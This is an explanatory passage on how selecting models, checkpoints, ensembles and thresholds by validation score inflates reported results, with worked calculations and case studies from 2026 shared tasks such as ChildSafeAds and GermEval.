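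Larger models' scores also vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models of 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building new training data to raise an accuracy score before they retrained one configuration with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. These estimates rely on a standard deviation from only three runs, two of which scored almost the same, so they mainly reflect the one low score.

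Other experiments also show occasional failures. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes runs of Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One seed did no worse than usual, another lost 11% and another collapsed. In contrast, *AQLoRA* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.25 points for runs on two models, one with 7 billion parameters. On the smaller model, results varied as much between runs with the same seed as between runs with different seeds, because the training software was not fully deterministic. A team that likes a particular seed's result should therefore keep the saved weights, since running the recipe again may produce a different model.

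Trying a few seeds therefore protects against failed runs. If one run scores 55% and another 80%, the difference is large enough to detect on 300 examples. But once the failed runs are excluded, choosing among the remaining seeds may help very little. Suppose 20 seeds have a true spread of 0.25 points, and any two differ in correctness on 10% of 300 examples. The formula then gives a real gain of 0.09 points and an optimism of 2.4 points.

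Training settings tend to matter more than the random seed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, on a task of classifying unsafe prompts. With learning rates fixed in advance, 10 of 15 LoRA seeds on one model scored below the worst seed of full fine-tuning. With selected learning rates, all 15 were within a point of full fine-tuning's median. A team with a limited number of runs should therefore use most of them to try different settings, such as the learning rate, and only a few to repeat a recipe that already works.

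### One held-out set or cross-validation

A team that takes its validation set from a small pool of labelled data has fewer examples left for training. If it holds out a fifth of 300 examples, it validates on 60, and the standard error at 80% accuracy is 5.2 points. With five-fold cross-validation, it trains each configuration five times and validates on a different fifth (or fold) each time, which brings the standard error closer to 2.3 points.

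Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared cross-validation with a single held-out validation set. Each search on two sets of medical images tried 50 configurations, retrained the winner on all the development images and scored it on a large test set. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Cross-validation brought the winner's validation score closer to its test score by 0.03 to 0.04 with 300 images and by 0.011 to 0.017 with 3,000. It improved the test score itself much less, by 0.005 to 0.021 with 300 images and by at most 0.005 with 1,000 or more, and required about five times as much training.

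Schneider and colleagues found the same imbalance in 14,400 searches, each trying 500 random configurations on 500 to 5,000 examples. According to their statistical model, five-fold cross-validation reduced optimism by 0.020 and selection loss by 0.006, compared with a single held-out fifth. Repeating the cross-validation five times reduced them by 0.028 and 0.007. Cross-validation therefore improves the accuracy of the reported figure more than the quality of the chosen model, and it doesn't remove optimism altogether. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn ran searches of 250 configurations on a data set about incomes. Optimism was 2.2 points with 500 held-out examples and still 1.3 points with ten-fold cross-validation.

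Cross-validation also scores a configuration, not a particular model. When the team retrains the winning configuration on all its data, the new model has its own seed and checkpoints, so any luck in the earlier runs does not carry over. The drawback is that no held-out examples remain to show whether the final run failed. The team can instead keep the five models from cross-validation and combine them. Related examples should always go into the same fold. Buturović kept all images of the same skin lesion together, and the equivalent for the ChildSafeAds data would be to keep each channel's videos together.

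### Whether to reshuffle the split

A search usually scores every configuration on the same held-out examples, but some researchers draw a new random split for each one. This should increase optimism because the candidates then share less of their error, and Schneider and colleagues observed this increase. In searches that selected on AUROC with a held-out set, reshuffling raised optimism by 0.055.

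Yet in the same searches, reshuffling lowered the selection loss by 0.006 and made overtuning rarer and milder. Schneider and colleagues call this a hedging effect. A plausible reason is that a single split can favour a whole group of similar settings, and trying more settings from that group won't correct the mistake. Using a new split each time makes those errors more likely to cancel out. Across all the metrics and validation methods they examined, however, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common.

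The evidence for reshuffling is even weaker for neural networks. On medical images, Buturović found that a fixed split gave a more accurate estimate than reshuffling in 11 of 12 conditions, with no consistent difference in test scores. A fine-tuning team has little reason to reshuffle, especially if it wants to keep one of the models it has already trained. In that case, models trained on different splits can't be compared fairly because they have no common set of unseen examples.

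### When to stop searching

The longer a search runs, the more chances there are for the validation score to be misleading. Schneider and colleagues measured how often this happens by reanalysing seven collections of searches, mostly over classifiers for tabular data. They divided each search's overtuning by the largest test improvement over the starting configuration that any front-runner had achieved. About 60% of searches had no overtuning. About 10% lost everything they had gained and ended with a configuration no better on test than the one they started with.

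These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no front-runner improved the test score by at least 0.001, so they describe only searches that had test gains that could be lost. They also vary a lot between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% lost all their gains. Overtuning was more common with small data sets, a single held-out set and flexible models. It also became more likely as a search went on, but the increase levelled off.

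*Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, applies the same ideas to language models. It covers 480 searches, with 30 repetitions for each combination of four models, two tasks and two search methods. Each search tried 30 configurations and scored each one at 10 to 25 checkpoints.

| Task | Validation examples | Optimism (points) | Overtuning (points) |
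|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,257 | just under 0.9 | 0.28 |
| SST-2, the sentiment of film reviews | 8,980 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

For 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, the formula gives an optimism of 2.6 points on BoolQ and 0.65 on SST-2. The actual optimism is about a third of that, which is reasonable because the searches covered a wide range of learning rates and many configurations did badly. If optimism grows in proportion to the standard error, it would be about 1.8 points with 300 BoolQ examples. The overtuning figures may be slightly too high because they compare the final choice with the highest of several noisy test scores.

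The thesis is limited to models with 2 to 33 million parameters and two tasks with two labels each, both with larger validation sets than most shared tasks. Its results on search methods also differ from those of Schneider and colleagues. Both studies compared random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to decide which configuration to try next. Schneider and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation caused overtuning slightly more often, but that the overtuning was smaller when it occurred. In the thesis, Bayesian optimisation led to more overtuning on average.

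Agbaria suggests that differences between the experiments could explain this, and differences in measurement may also explain part of it. Schneider and colleagues measured the size of overtuning only in searches where some occurred, and relative to the available improvement, while the thesis averages the lost accuracy over all searches. More frequent but smaller losses can still produce a higher average. The statistical evidence in the thesis is also weak, with a p-value of 0.042 from a test whose assumptions the data do not meet, as Agbaria acknowledges.

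Schröder and colleagues compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 data sets. On most of the classification data sets, the configurations that Bayesian optimisation proposed late in a search had validation scores that were too high on average, even before the best one was selected. On the income data, the optimism of Bayesian optimisation (how far its validation scores overstated performance) was 1.1 times that of random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found better configurations than random search.

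When the formula's assumptions hold, the winner's true accuracy keeps rising with the number of candidates, though very slowly, so these results don't mean that a longer search usually makes the model worse. In the earlier example with 300 validation examples, a true spread of one point and 70% of the error variance shared, going from 20 to 200 candidates raises the real gain from 1.2 to 1.7 points and optimism from 1.9 to 2.7. The case for stopping is mainly that the extra 180 runs add only half a point of true accuracy. The continued rise in true accuracy may also be why an automatic stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation reduced overtuning only a little in the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, who point out that stopping too early can miss better configurations.

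Other remedies also have drawbacks. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which holding out a separate set of examples for the final selection made results worse, because it left less data for the search. Buturović later tested cross-validation and reshuffling on image classifiers, with the results described above, and Agbaria cites a large comparison of remedies due to appear in 2026. For now, the easiest precaution is to set the number of configurations in advance and keep the starting configuration unless another beats it by more than the noise.

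Stopping weak runs early is a safer way to save computing time. Dodge and colleagues could often recognise failing runs within the first epoch, because those runs scored about the same as always choosing the most common label. For a budget equal to 20 full runs on one task, their best plan started 41 runs and continued the 11 most promising after 30% of training. The improvement was small but fairly consistent, though they measured it by the best validation score, which is inflated by selection. It is safest to stop only runs that have clearly failed, because early scores can't distinguish between good runs that are a point apart.

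### Warning signs in a training log

Suppose a run on 300 validation examples leaves this log:

| Step | Validation accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 | 0.52 |
| 150 | 80.0 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 82.0 | 0.53 |
| 250 | 80.3 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 80.7 | 0.64 |

The isolated peak at step 200 is the clearest warning sign. The weights change gradually, so a checkpoint that is really two points better would probably have neighbours that are also better. The step 200 checkpoint leads the next best by four examples. If the five checkpoints are equally accurate and any two of them differ in correctness on 6% of the examples, chance would produce a peak this far above the average in about one run in five. *What Broke & Why* describes selecting on gaps like this and later finding that they were smaller than the noise.

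The loss reaches its minimum at step 150 and then rises while accuracy holds steady. The rise suggests that the model is becoming overconfident, which matters if the team plans to average its probabilities with those of other models. Given the results of Chang and colleagues, the rise alone is not a reason to go back to step 150.

A team can also measure the noise directly by calculating the standard deviation of the logged scores after accuracy has levelled off. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), about 20 checkpoints are enough to estimate this within a fifth of its true value. Five, as in the table, give only a rough idea. A new best score that beats the old one by less than one standard deviation is weak evidence of progress. A long series of such small improvements, each an example or two above the last, is a sign that the search has started to fit the validation set.

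Some signs of inflated scores appear only when the team compares runs. If two seeds of the same configuration differ by more than the best and second-best configurations do, the ranking is not yet reliable. If the winner loses its lead when retrained with a new seed, the lead was probably luck. With macro-F1, the team should also log the F1 of each label, so that it can spot a jump that comes from a rare label.

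## Choosing ensemble members, weights and thresholds on the validation set

A team can combine several models by averaging the probabilities they give to each label or by letting each model vote for a label. Such ensembles are often more accurate than their members because the models make different mistakes. But the team must choose which models to include, how much weight to give each one and, on some tasks, how many votes a label needs. If it makes these choices by validation score, it searches through far more candidates than when it picks a single model.

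A team with 31 models can choose a single model in 31 ways, but it can choose an ensemble of eight different models in 7,888,725 ways. If the ensemble has 50 places and models can repeat, there are about 9 × 10²¹ possible combinations. Ensembles from one pool share many members, so the effective number of candidates is much smaller than these counts.

Even so, searching over ensembles adds a new source of luck. An ensemble's accuracy depends on its members' accuracies and on whether they get different examples wrong, so the best ensemble of eight may not be the eight highest-scoring models. The search therefore favours models whose mistakes happen not to overlap on these 300 examples, and some of that advantage disappears on new ones.

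### Greedy ensemble selection

Nobody needs to score millions of ensembles, because a much shorter search usually finds a good one. Greedy ensemble selection, which Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2004, builds the ensemble one model at a time. Many AutoML systems (programs that choose and tune models automatically) use it. Purucker, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Q(D)O-ES*, set out the steps in a form close to this:

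1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For each model in the pool, calculate the validation score that the ensemble would have with one more copy of that model.
3. Add the model that gives the best score, and break ties by some rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, such as 50.
5. Return the best ensemble from any round.

A model's weight in the final average is its number of copies divided by the total number of copies. With 31 models and 50 rounds, the procedure scores 1,550 ensembles. AutoGluon, a widely used AutoML system, follows all five steps. Auto-Sklearn, an older system, skips the last step and returns the ensemble from the final round, so it relies a little less on the validation score.

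To see how the rounds work, suppose a team has four models and six validation examples with two possible labels. The table gives the probability each model assigns to each example's correct label. A model is right when this probability is above 0.5.

| Model | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 |
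| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2 |

In the first round, the team adds A, which gets four examples right. In the second, adding A again, or adding C or D, would leave the score at four. Adding B raises it to five, because the average probability on example 5 goes from 0.4 to 0.6. In the third, adding A, B or C would leave the score at five, while adding D raises it to six. The final ensemble is A, B and D with equal weights, and it gets every validation example right.

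D is the worst of the four models, and it was selected because of one example, example 5. An ensemble of A, B and C would also get example 6 right, but it would give the correct label for example 5 an average probability of 0.467, compared with 0.533 with D. Example 5 also decided the second round. Without it, all four possible additions would have tied at four out of five, and the choice would have depended on the tie-breaking rule.

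The same thing happens on a smaller scale with 300 examples. Suppose the ensemble has eight members, and adding any one of 31 candidate models would change whether it is right on 2% of the examples without improving its accuracy on average. The standard error of the measured change is √(0.02/300), or 0.8 points. If the 31 changes were independent, the best addition would appear to raise accuracy by 1.7 points. Real additions are correlated, so the apparent gain would be smaller, but the procedure would still usually find a model that seems to help.

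### Safeguards against overfitting

The procedure above already includes one safeguard, selection with replacement, which lets the team add a good model more than once to give it more weight. Without replacement, the team would have to add a new model each round, and only worse ones would be left once the good ones ran out.

The four-model example shows this if the team selects on the average loss instead of accuracy. The team starts with A, which has the lowest loss, 0.5305. In the second round, the team adds A again, which leaves the loss unchanged, because adding B, the best alternative, would raise it to 0.5394. In the third round, adding B lowers the loss slightly, to 0.5295. The final ensemble gives A a weight of two-thirds and B one-third, and it gets five of the six examples right. The team never adds D.

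Another safeguard is to score the possible additions in each round on a new random sample of the validation examples, drawn with replacement. Each example is missing from about a third of these samples, so no single example can determine the choice in every round. The team can also run the whole selection several times on different samples and average the resulting ensembles, but the final ensemble may then be large and slow to run.

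A sorted start begins with the few models that score best on their own instead of with an empty ensemble. This avoids the earliest rounds, which are the riskiest because each new model makes up a large share of a small ensemble. In the example, D made up a third of the final ensemble. But the number of starting models is one more thing to choose, and the top few may be nearly identical.

In an early test on small validation sets, these safeguards helped less than the choice of metric. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned image classifiers on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, using 800 for training and 200 for choosing the ensemble. For most ensembles, they trained 60 models per task and greedily selected up to 15.

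At first they selected on accuracy, where one image changes the score by half a percentage point, so the choice of which model to add depended on single images, and several ensembles often tied. When they selected on log loss instead, the ensembles did better on test data, and test accuracy rose steadily as they allowed more members. For small ensembles, however, selecting on accuracy worked better. Resampling the validation images helped slightly with accuracy and not at all with log loss. Selection with replacement did not reduce overfitting in their experiments, although Caruana and colleagues had reported that it did.

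A larger pool of models didn't help either. Mustafa and colleagues fine-tuned all 244 of their specialised pre-trained models with four settings each, and ensembles selected from the resulting 976 candidates averaged 76.20% on the test sets. When they first used a test that needs little compute to pick 15 promising pre-trained models per task, and fine-tuned only those, ensembles selected from the resulting 60 candidates averaged 76.41%. The difference is too small to show that the smaller pool is better.

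These results are still good evidence for ensembles. A single fine-tuned model of the same size averaged 70.6%, while the greedy ensembles averaged 73.7% to 77.6%. With only 200 validation images, the benefit of combining models was much larger than any harm from choosing them imperfectly.

### Fitting the weights

Greedy selection limits the weights to simple fractions, but a team could instead use an optimiser that can set them to any numbers. Purucker and Beel (2023), in *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, compared greedy selection with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser. CMA-ES repeatedly tries many random sets of weights around its current best estimate and moves the estimate towards those that scored well. In their basic version, the weights could be negative and did not have to add up to one.

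They used 71 tabular data sets with 2 to 24 models each, and let both methods score the same number of ensembles. They measured either AUROC or balanced accuracy, which is the share of each label's true cases that the system finds, averaged over the labels. The table shows the average rank of CMA-ES, from 1 (best) to 3, when compared with greedy selection and the single best model.

| Metric | Labels | Rank on validation data | Rank on test data |
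|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Two | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | More than two | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| AUROC | Two | 1.02 | 1.83 |
| AUROC | More than two | 1.42 | 2.12 |

On balanced accuracy, CMA-ES beat greedy selection on both validation and test data. On AUROC, it beat greedy selection on validation data but did worse on test data, and the test difference was significant for data sets with more than two labels. Purucker and Beel did not establish why the metric matters so much.

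They then fixed CMA-ES's overfitting on AUROC by restricting its weights to the form that greedy selection produces. They made the weights positive, rounded them to multiples of 1/50, dropped the tiny ones and made the total equal one. The average number of models with nonzero weight fell from 12.9 to 6.3, close to greedy selection's 5.8. The ensembles then ranked about the same on validation and test data and performed about as well as greedy ones. But the same restrictions made CMA-ES worse on balanced accuracy, where it had not overfitted.

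A team that ranks systems by macro-F1 can't tell from these results which method to use. Macro-F1 depends on predicted labels, as balanced accuracy does, but the comparison did not include it. The conditions were also more favourable than in a typical shared task, because the validation predictions came from repeated cross-validation over all the training data rather than from a few hundred held-out examples.

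In the other 2023 comparison, Purucker and colleagues used weaker validation data, a single held-out third of the training examples. They tested two evolutionary searches, which keep a population of ensembles, combine the good ones and make random changes. On validation data, both searches were significantly better than greedy selection on each metric, both for tasks with two labels and for tasks with more. On test data, neither was significantly better in any of these comparisons, so the more thorough searching had mostly improved the fit to the validation set.

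Greedy selection may therefore benefit from its limited search. It can't find pairs of models that help only when both are added, and on a small validation set many such pairs would look good by chance. All the ensemble methods still beat the single best model on average on test data, although they did worse on some data sets.

Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Neural Ensemblers*, trained a small neural network to combine the models' predictions, so that each model's influence could differ from one example to the next. This flexibility makes overfitting easier, so they hid a random three-quarters of the models from the network at each training step, which kept it from relying on any one model. In most of their experiments, hiding some models worked better than hiding none, and hiding nearly all of them made results worse.

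One of their collections consists of fine-tuned text classifiers, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The table gives each method's average test result relative to the single model with the best validation score, so numbers below 1 are improvements.

| Method | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.949 | 0.694 |
| Neural network that outputs weights | 0.953 | 0.695 |
| Neural network that outputs the prediction | 0.949 | 0.756 |
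| Average of the five best models | 0.951 | 0.841 |
| Weights fitted by CMA-ES | 0.949 | 1.236 |
| Average of all models | 1.071 | 0.907 |

Most methods made about 5% fewer errors than the single best model, which would reduce an error rate of 20% to 19%. The regularised network had no advantage over greedy selection here, though it was significantly better on collections with many labels. Averaging every model produced more errors than using the single best one, probably because the pools contained some poor models. The results for CMA-ES again depended on the metric. It matched the other methods on errors, but its loss was 24% higher than the single best model's. These results give little reason to fit anything more elaborate than a greedy ensemble for an ordinary text classification task with a few labels.

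### A tuned ensemble that gained almost nothing on test data

Ensembles can also combine outputs other than label probabilities, such as lists of genes. In *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a description of a laboratory experiment that switches off or alters genes, then lists the 100 genes most likely to have the effect under study. A score of 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The 218 validation entries come from only 143 separate experiments.

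The researchers first used a language model to write a program that combined gene lists from several other models. It rewrote the program repeatedly, guided by the validation score. The resulting ensembles scored up to about 25% higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest single model, on validation data, but hardly any higher on the test set.

They then fixed the general form of the program and tuned its numbers. Each model gave a gene a score of 1/(K + the gene's position in that model's list), where K is a constant, and the program added up the scores. An optimiser adjusted K, the weight of each model, bonuses for genes that several models listed, and the use of results from similar past experiments. This version overfitted too, and the researchers traced this to the large number of models and the data from past experiments. They removed that data and kept three models with equal weights.

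| System | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| Three equally weighted models | 0.186 | 0.163 |

The simpler ensemble led by about 9% on validation data and 4% on the test set. In its published code, the bonuses for agreement apply only when at least five models list the same gene. The ensemble has only three models, so the bonuses never apply, and K is the only tuned number that affects the result.

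Overfitting may not be the only reason the larger gains disappeared. The validation experiments date from 2021 and the test experiments from later years, with a different mix of biological questions. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 9% lower on the test set. Comparing each ensemble with Gemini 3 Pro on the same data removes this general difference in difficulty, but the best way to combine the models may also differ between the two sets.

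### Tuning thresholds

When an example can have several labels, the system also needs a rule for when a label applies. The usual rule is a probability threshold, such as 0.5. A different threshold often gives a higher F1 for rare labels, so teams tune one for each label.

With only a few true cases, a tuned threshold can depend on a single example. Suppose a label has five true cases in the validation set. The team sorts the examples by the probability the model gives the label, and the true cases come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 15th. Applying the label to the top four examples finds three of the five cases, for an F1 of 6/9, or 0.67. Applying it to the top seven finds four cases, for an F1 of 8/12, also 0.67. A rule that prefers the higher threshold in a tie would choose the top four. If the third true case came 5th instead of 4th, the top five would give an F1 of only 0.60, and the team would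 choose the top seven. That one-place change would make the team apply the label nearly twice as often on new data.

For the Nürnberg system for ChildSafeAds, Steigerwald and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each label and each trained model. They tried 39 values on the part of the training data that the model had not seen and kept the best, choosing the higher one in a tie. A label that applies to 1% of examples has about five cases in such a part.

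### The ChildSafeAds ensembles

The same system's ensembles usually had nine members. Steigerwald and colleagues trained each configuration five times in a five-fold cross-validation that kept each channel's videos in the same fold, then used the three copies that scored best on their held-out folds. Three configurations with three copies each gave nine votes, and a label needed five. To make the members' errors differ, each ensemble had to include at least two base models and mix models that write out the label as text with models that have a classification layer.

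The team chose configurations mainly by the average score of their three best copies. That figure is too high, partly because averaging the best three of five scores raises it by about 0.55 standard deviations of the fold scores, even when all five copies are equally good. It is also inflated because the team tuned the thresholds and chose the best point in training on the same held-out folds that produced the scores. The team acknowledges that the figure could help rank configurations but could not predict the test score.

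The team had little reason to trust the development set, since its rankings of 300 ensembles on the two halves of the set correlated at only 0.03 to 0.37. On the first subtask, classifying the type of commercial offer, the best ensemble on one half scored 0.267 lower on the other. Two of the five labels cover 93% of the data, so each half has only about 18 examples of the other three combined, and a few examples can change macro-F1 considerably.

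The team nevertheless let the development set decide two things in its third submission. The table shows the test scores of its first four.

| Submission | Type of offer | Product category | Legal risk flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same mix of configurations for every subtask | 0.594 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| 2. Highest cross-validation scores | 0.621 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| 3. Some choices made on development data | 0.534 | 0.824 | 0.648 |
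| 4. Retrained on training and development data | 0.646 | 0.772 | 0.653 |

For the type of offer, the third submission is the entry described earlier, which the team picked by its development score and which did worst on the test set. Its looser voting rule required only three of nine votes for the rarer labels and two for "other". Because the test labels are secret, nobody outside the organisers can separate the effect of the new members from that of the looser rule.

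The change to the legal risk flags is easier to interpret, because the nine models stayed the same. The team lowered the threshold from five votes to four because this raised the development score from 0.715 to 0.732. The test score went from 0.651 to 0.648. That loss is too small to be meaningful, but the development gain of 0.017 did not carry over to the test set. For the product category, a lower threshold had reduced the development score, so the team kept the original threshold and added a fourth configuration trained only on the rarer labels. This raised the test score by 0.004, which is also too little to count as evidence.

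A simpler check had already suggested that five votes was about right. The systems assigned an average of 1.33 risk flags per example, close to the 1.35 in the labelled data. If a lower threshold moves the average well away from the labelled one, the team has reason to doubt any gain in the development score. This check uses only one number per subtask, so it leaves little room for overfitting.

For the fourth submission, the team retrained the models on the development data as well, but it also used different configurations. This submission did better than the second on the type of offer and worse on the product category, and the team could not attribute either change to one cause. The team's final entry, assembled from parts of these submissions, had the best scores in the competition for product categories and risk flags but was far behind the leader on the type of offer.

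The paper used cross-validation because it scored each configuration on all 2,353 training examples instead of the 504 in the development set. If the examples are equally independent in both sets, this makes the random error less than half as large. The paper doesn't claim that cross-validation was a better way to choose, and it didn't measure whether cross-validation ranked the ensembles more consistently than the development set did.

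### The GermEval ensembles

The same three researchers won all four subtasks of another 2026 competition with a similar system, and there the cross-validation scores appeared to predict the test scores very well (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*). The task was to detect harmful content in German tweets from a right-wing extremist network, with subtasks covering calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and defamation. Most of the 23,829 training tweets had labels for at least two subtasks.

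This time the team used cross-validation to score whole ensembles, not only their separate parts. Each configuration had five trained copies, and each tweet was in the training data of four of them. To score an ensemble of three configurations, the team took each configuration's vote from the copy that had not trained on the tweet. The majority vote was the ensemble's prediction, and the team calculated macro-F1 over the whole training set. Any team that runs cross-validation can easily do the same, because it already has the necessary predictions. The method doesn't reproduce the final system exactly, since most of the submitted ensembles used nine votes per tweet instead of three.

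The team made six submissions for each subtask, and the correlation between the estimate and the test score was 0.95 across the 24 results. Most of this correlation comes from differences between subtasks. Test scores were around 89 for calls to action and around 52 for violence, on a scale of 0 to 100, and almost any estimate would rank those two correctly. A team choosing an ensemble needs to compare ensembles on the same subtask, so the table gives the correlations within each subtask, calculated from the published scores.

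| Subtask | Range of estimates | Range of test scores | Correlation | Test rank of the ensemble with the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 84.9–87.5 | 88.4–89.6 | −0.15 | 1st of 6 |
| Democratic order | 63.6–72.4 | 64.4–71.6 | 0.26 | 6th of 6 |
| Violence | 51.6–66.3 | 50.4–54.8 | −0.61 | 5th of 6 |
| Defamation | 79.3–82.1 | 78.6–83.0 | 0.90 | Joint 1st of 6 |

Six results per subtask are too few for precise correlations, and a single submission can change them a lot. Without the fourth submission, for example, the correlation for the democratic order subtask would be 0.88. The test scores for calls to action were too close together to rank meaningfully. Defamation was the only subtask where the estimates were clearly a useful guide to choosing an ensemble.

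The number of examples of the rarest label fits this pattern better than the total number of training examples. Defamation had the fewest training examples, about 3,300, but it had 415 examples of its rarer label. The violence subtask had only 27 tweets that glorified violence and 74 that expressed the author's own readiness for it. Macro-F1 gives each of those labels as much weight as the label for harmless tweets, which covered 97% of that subtask.

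The last three submissions on violence also included a configuration trained only on tweets with a harmful label, so it could never vote for "harmless". Their average estimate was 9.4 points higher than that of the first three submissions, but their average test score was 2.4 points lower. According to Steigerwald and colleagues, these submissions found more of the rare labels in cross-validation, but this did not carry over to the test set. The worst submission on the democratic order also included such a configuration, and it applied the harmful labels too often. The same design gave the best test score on that subtask when that configuration used a much larger base model.

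The figures of 0.95 for GermEval and 0.03 to 0.37 for ChildSafeAds are therefore weak evidence on whether cross-validation is better than a development set. The GermEval figure mixes subtasks of very different difficulty and covers submissions that were deliberately varied. The ChildSafeAds figures compare 300 ensembles within one subtask, on halves of 252 examples. Settling the question would require ranking the same ensembles both ways and comparing each ranking with the test scores.

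In response to this problem, the team checked how often each ensemble predicted the most common label on the test tweets before submitting it, and discarded the ensemble if this was far below that label's frequency in the training data. The check needs no test labels, though some competitions may restrict what teams can do with the test inputs. It catches an ensemble that predicts rare labels much too often, but not one that predicts them at the right rate on the wrong tweets.

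## Averaging and voting by a fixed rule

A team can also combine models by a fixed rule, without searching for the best combination. For example, it might decide before training to run nine seeds of one recipe, give each an equal vote and submit the result regardless of the validation scores. A fixed rule has two benefits that are easy to confuse.

Combining models can raise true accuracy, and fixing the rule in advance prevents selection optimism because the team never picks the model with the best validation score. A team that decides in advance to submit the last checkpoint of one run also avoids this optimism, but gains nothing from combining. A greedy ensemble usually gains from combining, but its validation score is inflated.

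The rule has to cover every decision, including how many models take part and what happens in a tie. If a team tries an equal vote, a weighted vote and a top-five vote on the validation set and then keeps the best one, it is selecting again.

### Ways of combining models

Probability averaging and majority voting can disagree, because a vote counts only each model's preferred label. Suppose three models choose between two labels and give the correct one probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.60, so averaging gets the example right, while voting gets it wrong by two to one. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.55, voting is right and averaging is wrong. Averaging works best when the models' confidence reflects how likely they are to be right, since one overconfident model can outweigh two others.

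In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), three fine-tuned models vote, and the system averages their probabilities only if all three disagree. The paper favours voting over a learned combination because voting needs no extra labelled data and learned weights could overfit with so few models. Two of the models disagreed on 14.2% of the test examples, so there were many errors that a vote could correct.

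Weight averaging combines the models' weights instead of their outputs, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of its members. It generally works only for models that started from the same pre-trained weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) averaged models that had been pre-trained separately, and the results were close to random on later tasks.

Voting can also use a single model. In a method called self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times, writing out its reasoning with some randomness, and the most common answer is chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

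### How much a vote can gain

Suppose nine models each label 70% of examples correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five of the nine are right. The probability of exactly k correct votes is C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of nine. Summing over k from five to nine gives a majority accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 78.4% for three such models. By Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

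Language models don't make independent errors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained on overlapping data acquire common biases, so they can't be fully independent. Some examples are also harder than others for every model. Suppose each of the nine models is right on 80% of the easier four-fifths of the examples but only 30% of the remaining fifth, for an overall accuracy of 70%. The vote gets 98% of the easier examples right but only 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 80.4%. The gain is about half as large as before, although the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.19.

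Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses a common formula for the loss from correlation. The average of N votes with pairwise correlation ρ has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of one vote. It is therefore as noisy as the average of this many independent votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6 independent votes. At 0.4, 31 votes count as 2.4, and the count can't exceed 2.5 however many votes are added. The formula describes the noise in the vote share, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of the majority. But it explains why a tenth seed of the same recipe adds little, while a different kind of model may add more.

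*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used ten benchmarks to compare the 200 ensembles with the highest diversity scores to others whose members were about equally capable. The more diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine, but the differences were small. On MMLU-Pro, for example, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the others.

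### Optimism in a top-five ensemble

Many teams rank their models by validation score and average the top five, rather than searching for an ensemble or using every model. Among 20 equally good models with independent errors, the best score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, and the top five scores are on average 1.21 too high. On 300 examples at 80% accuracy, that is 4.3 points for the best model and an average of 2.8 points for the top five, about a third less.

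If the models differ in quality, the top five are on average a little less accurate than the winner. In the earlier example, with a true spread of one point and 70% of the error variance shared, the winner is 1.16 points better than the average model, and the top five are on average 0.75 points better. The ensemble has to make up that difference of about 0.4 points before it improves on the winner.

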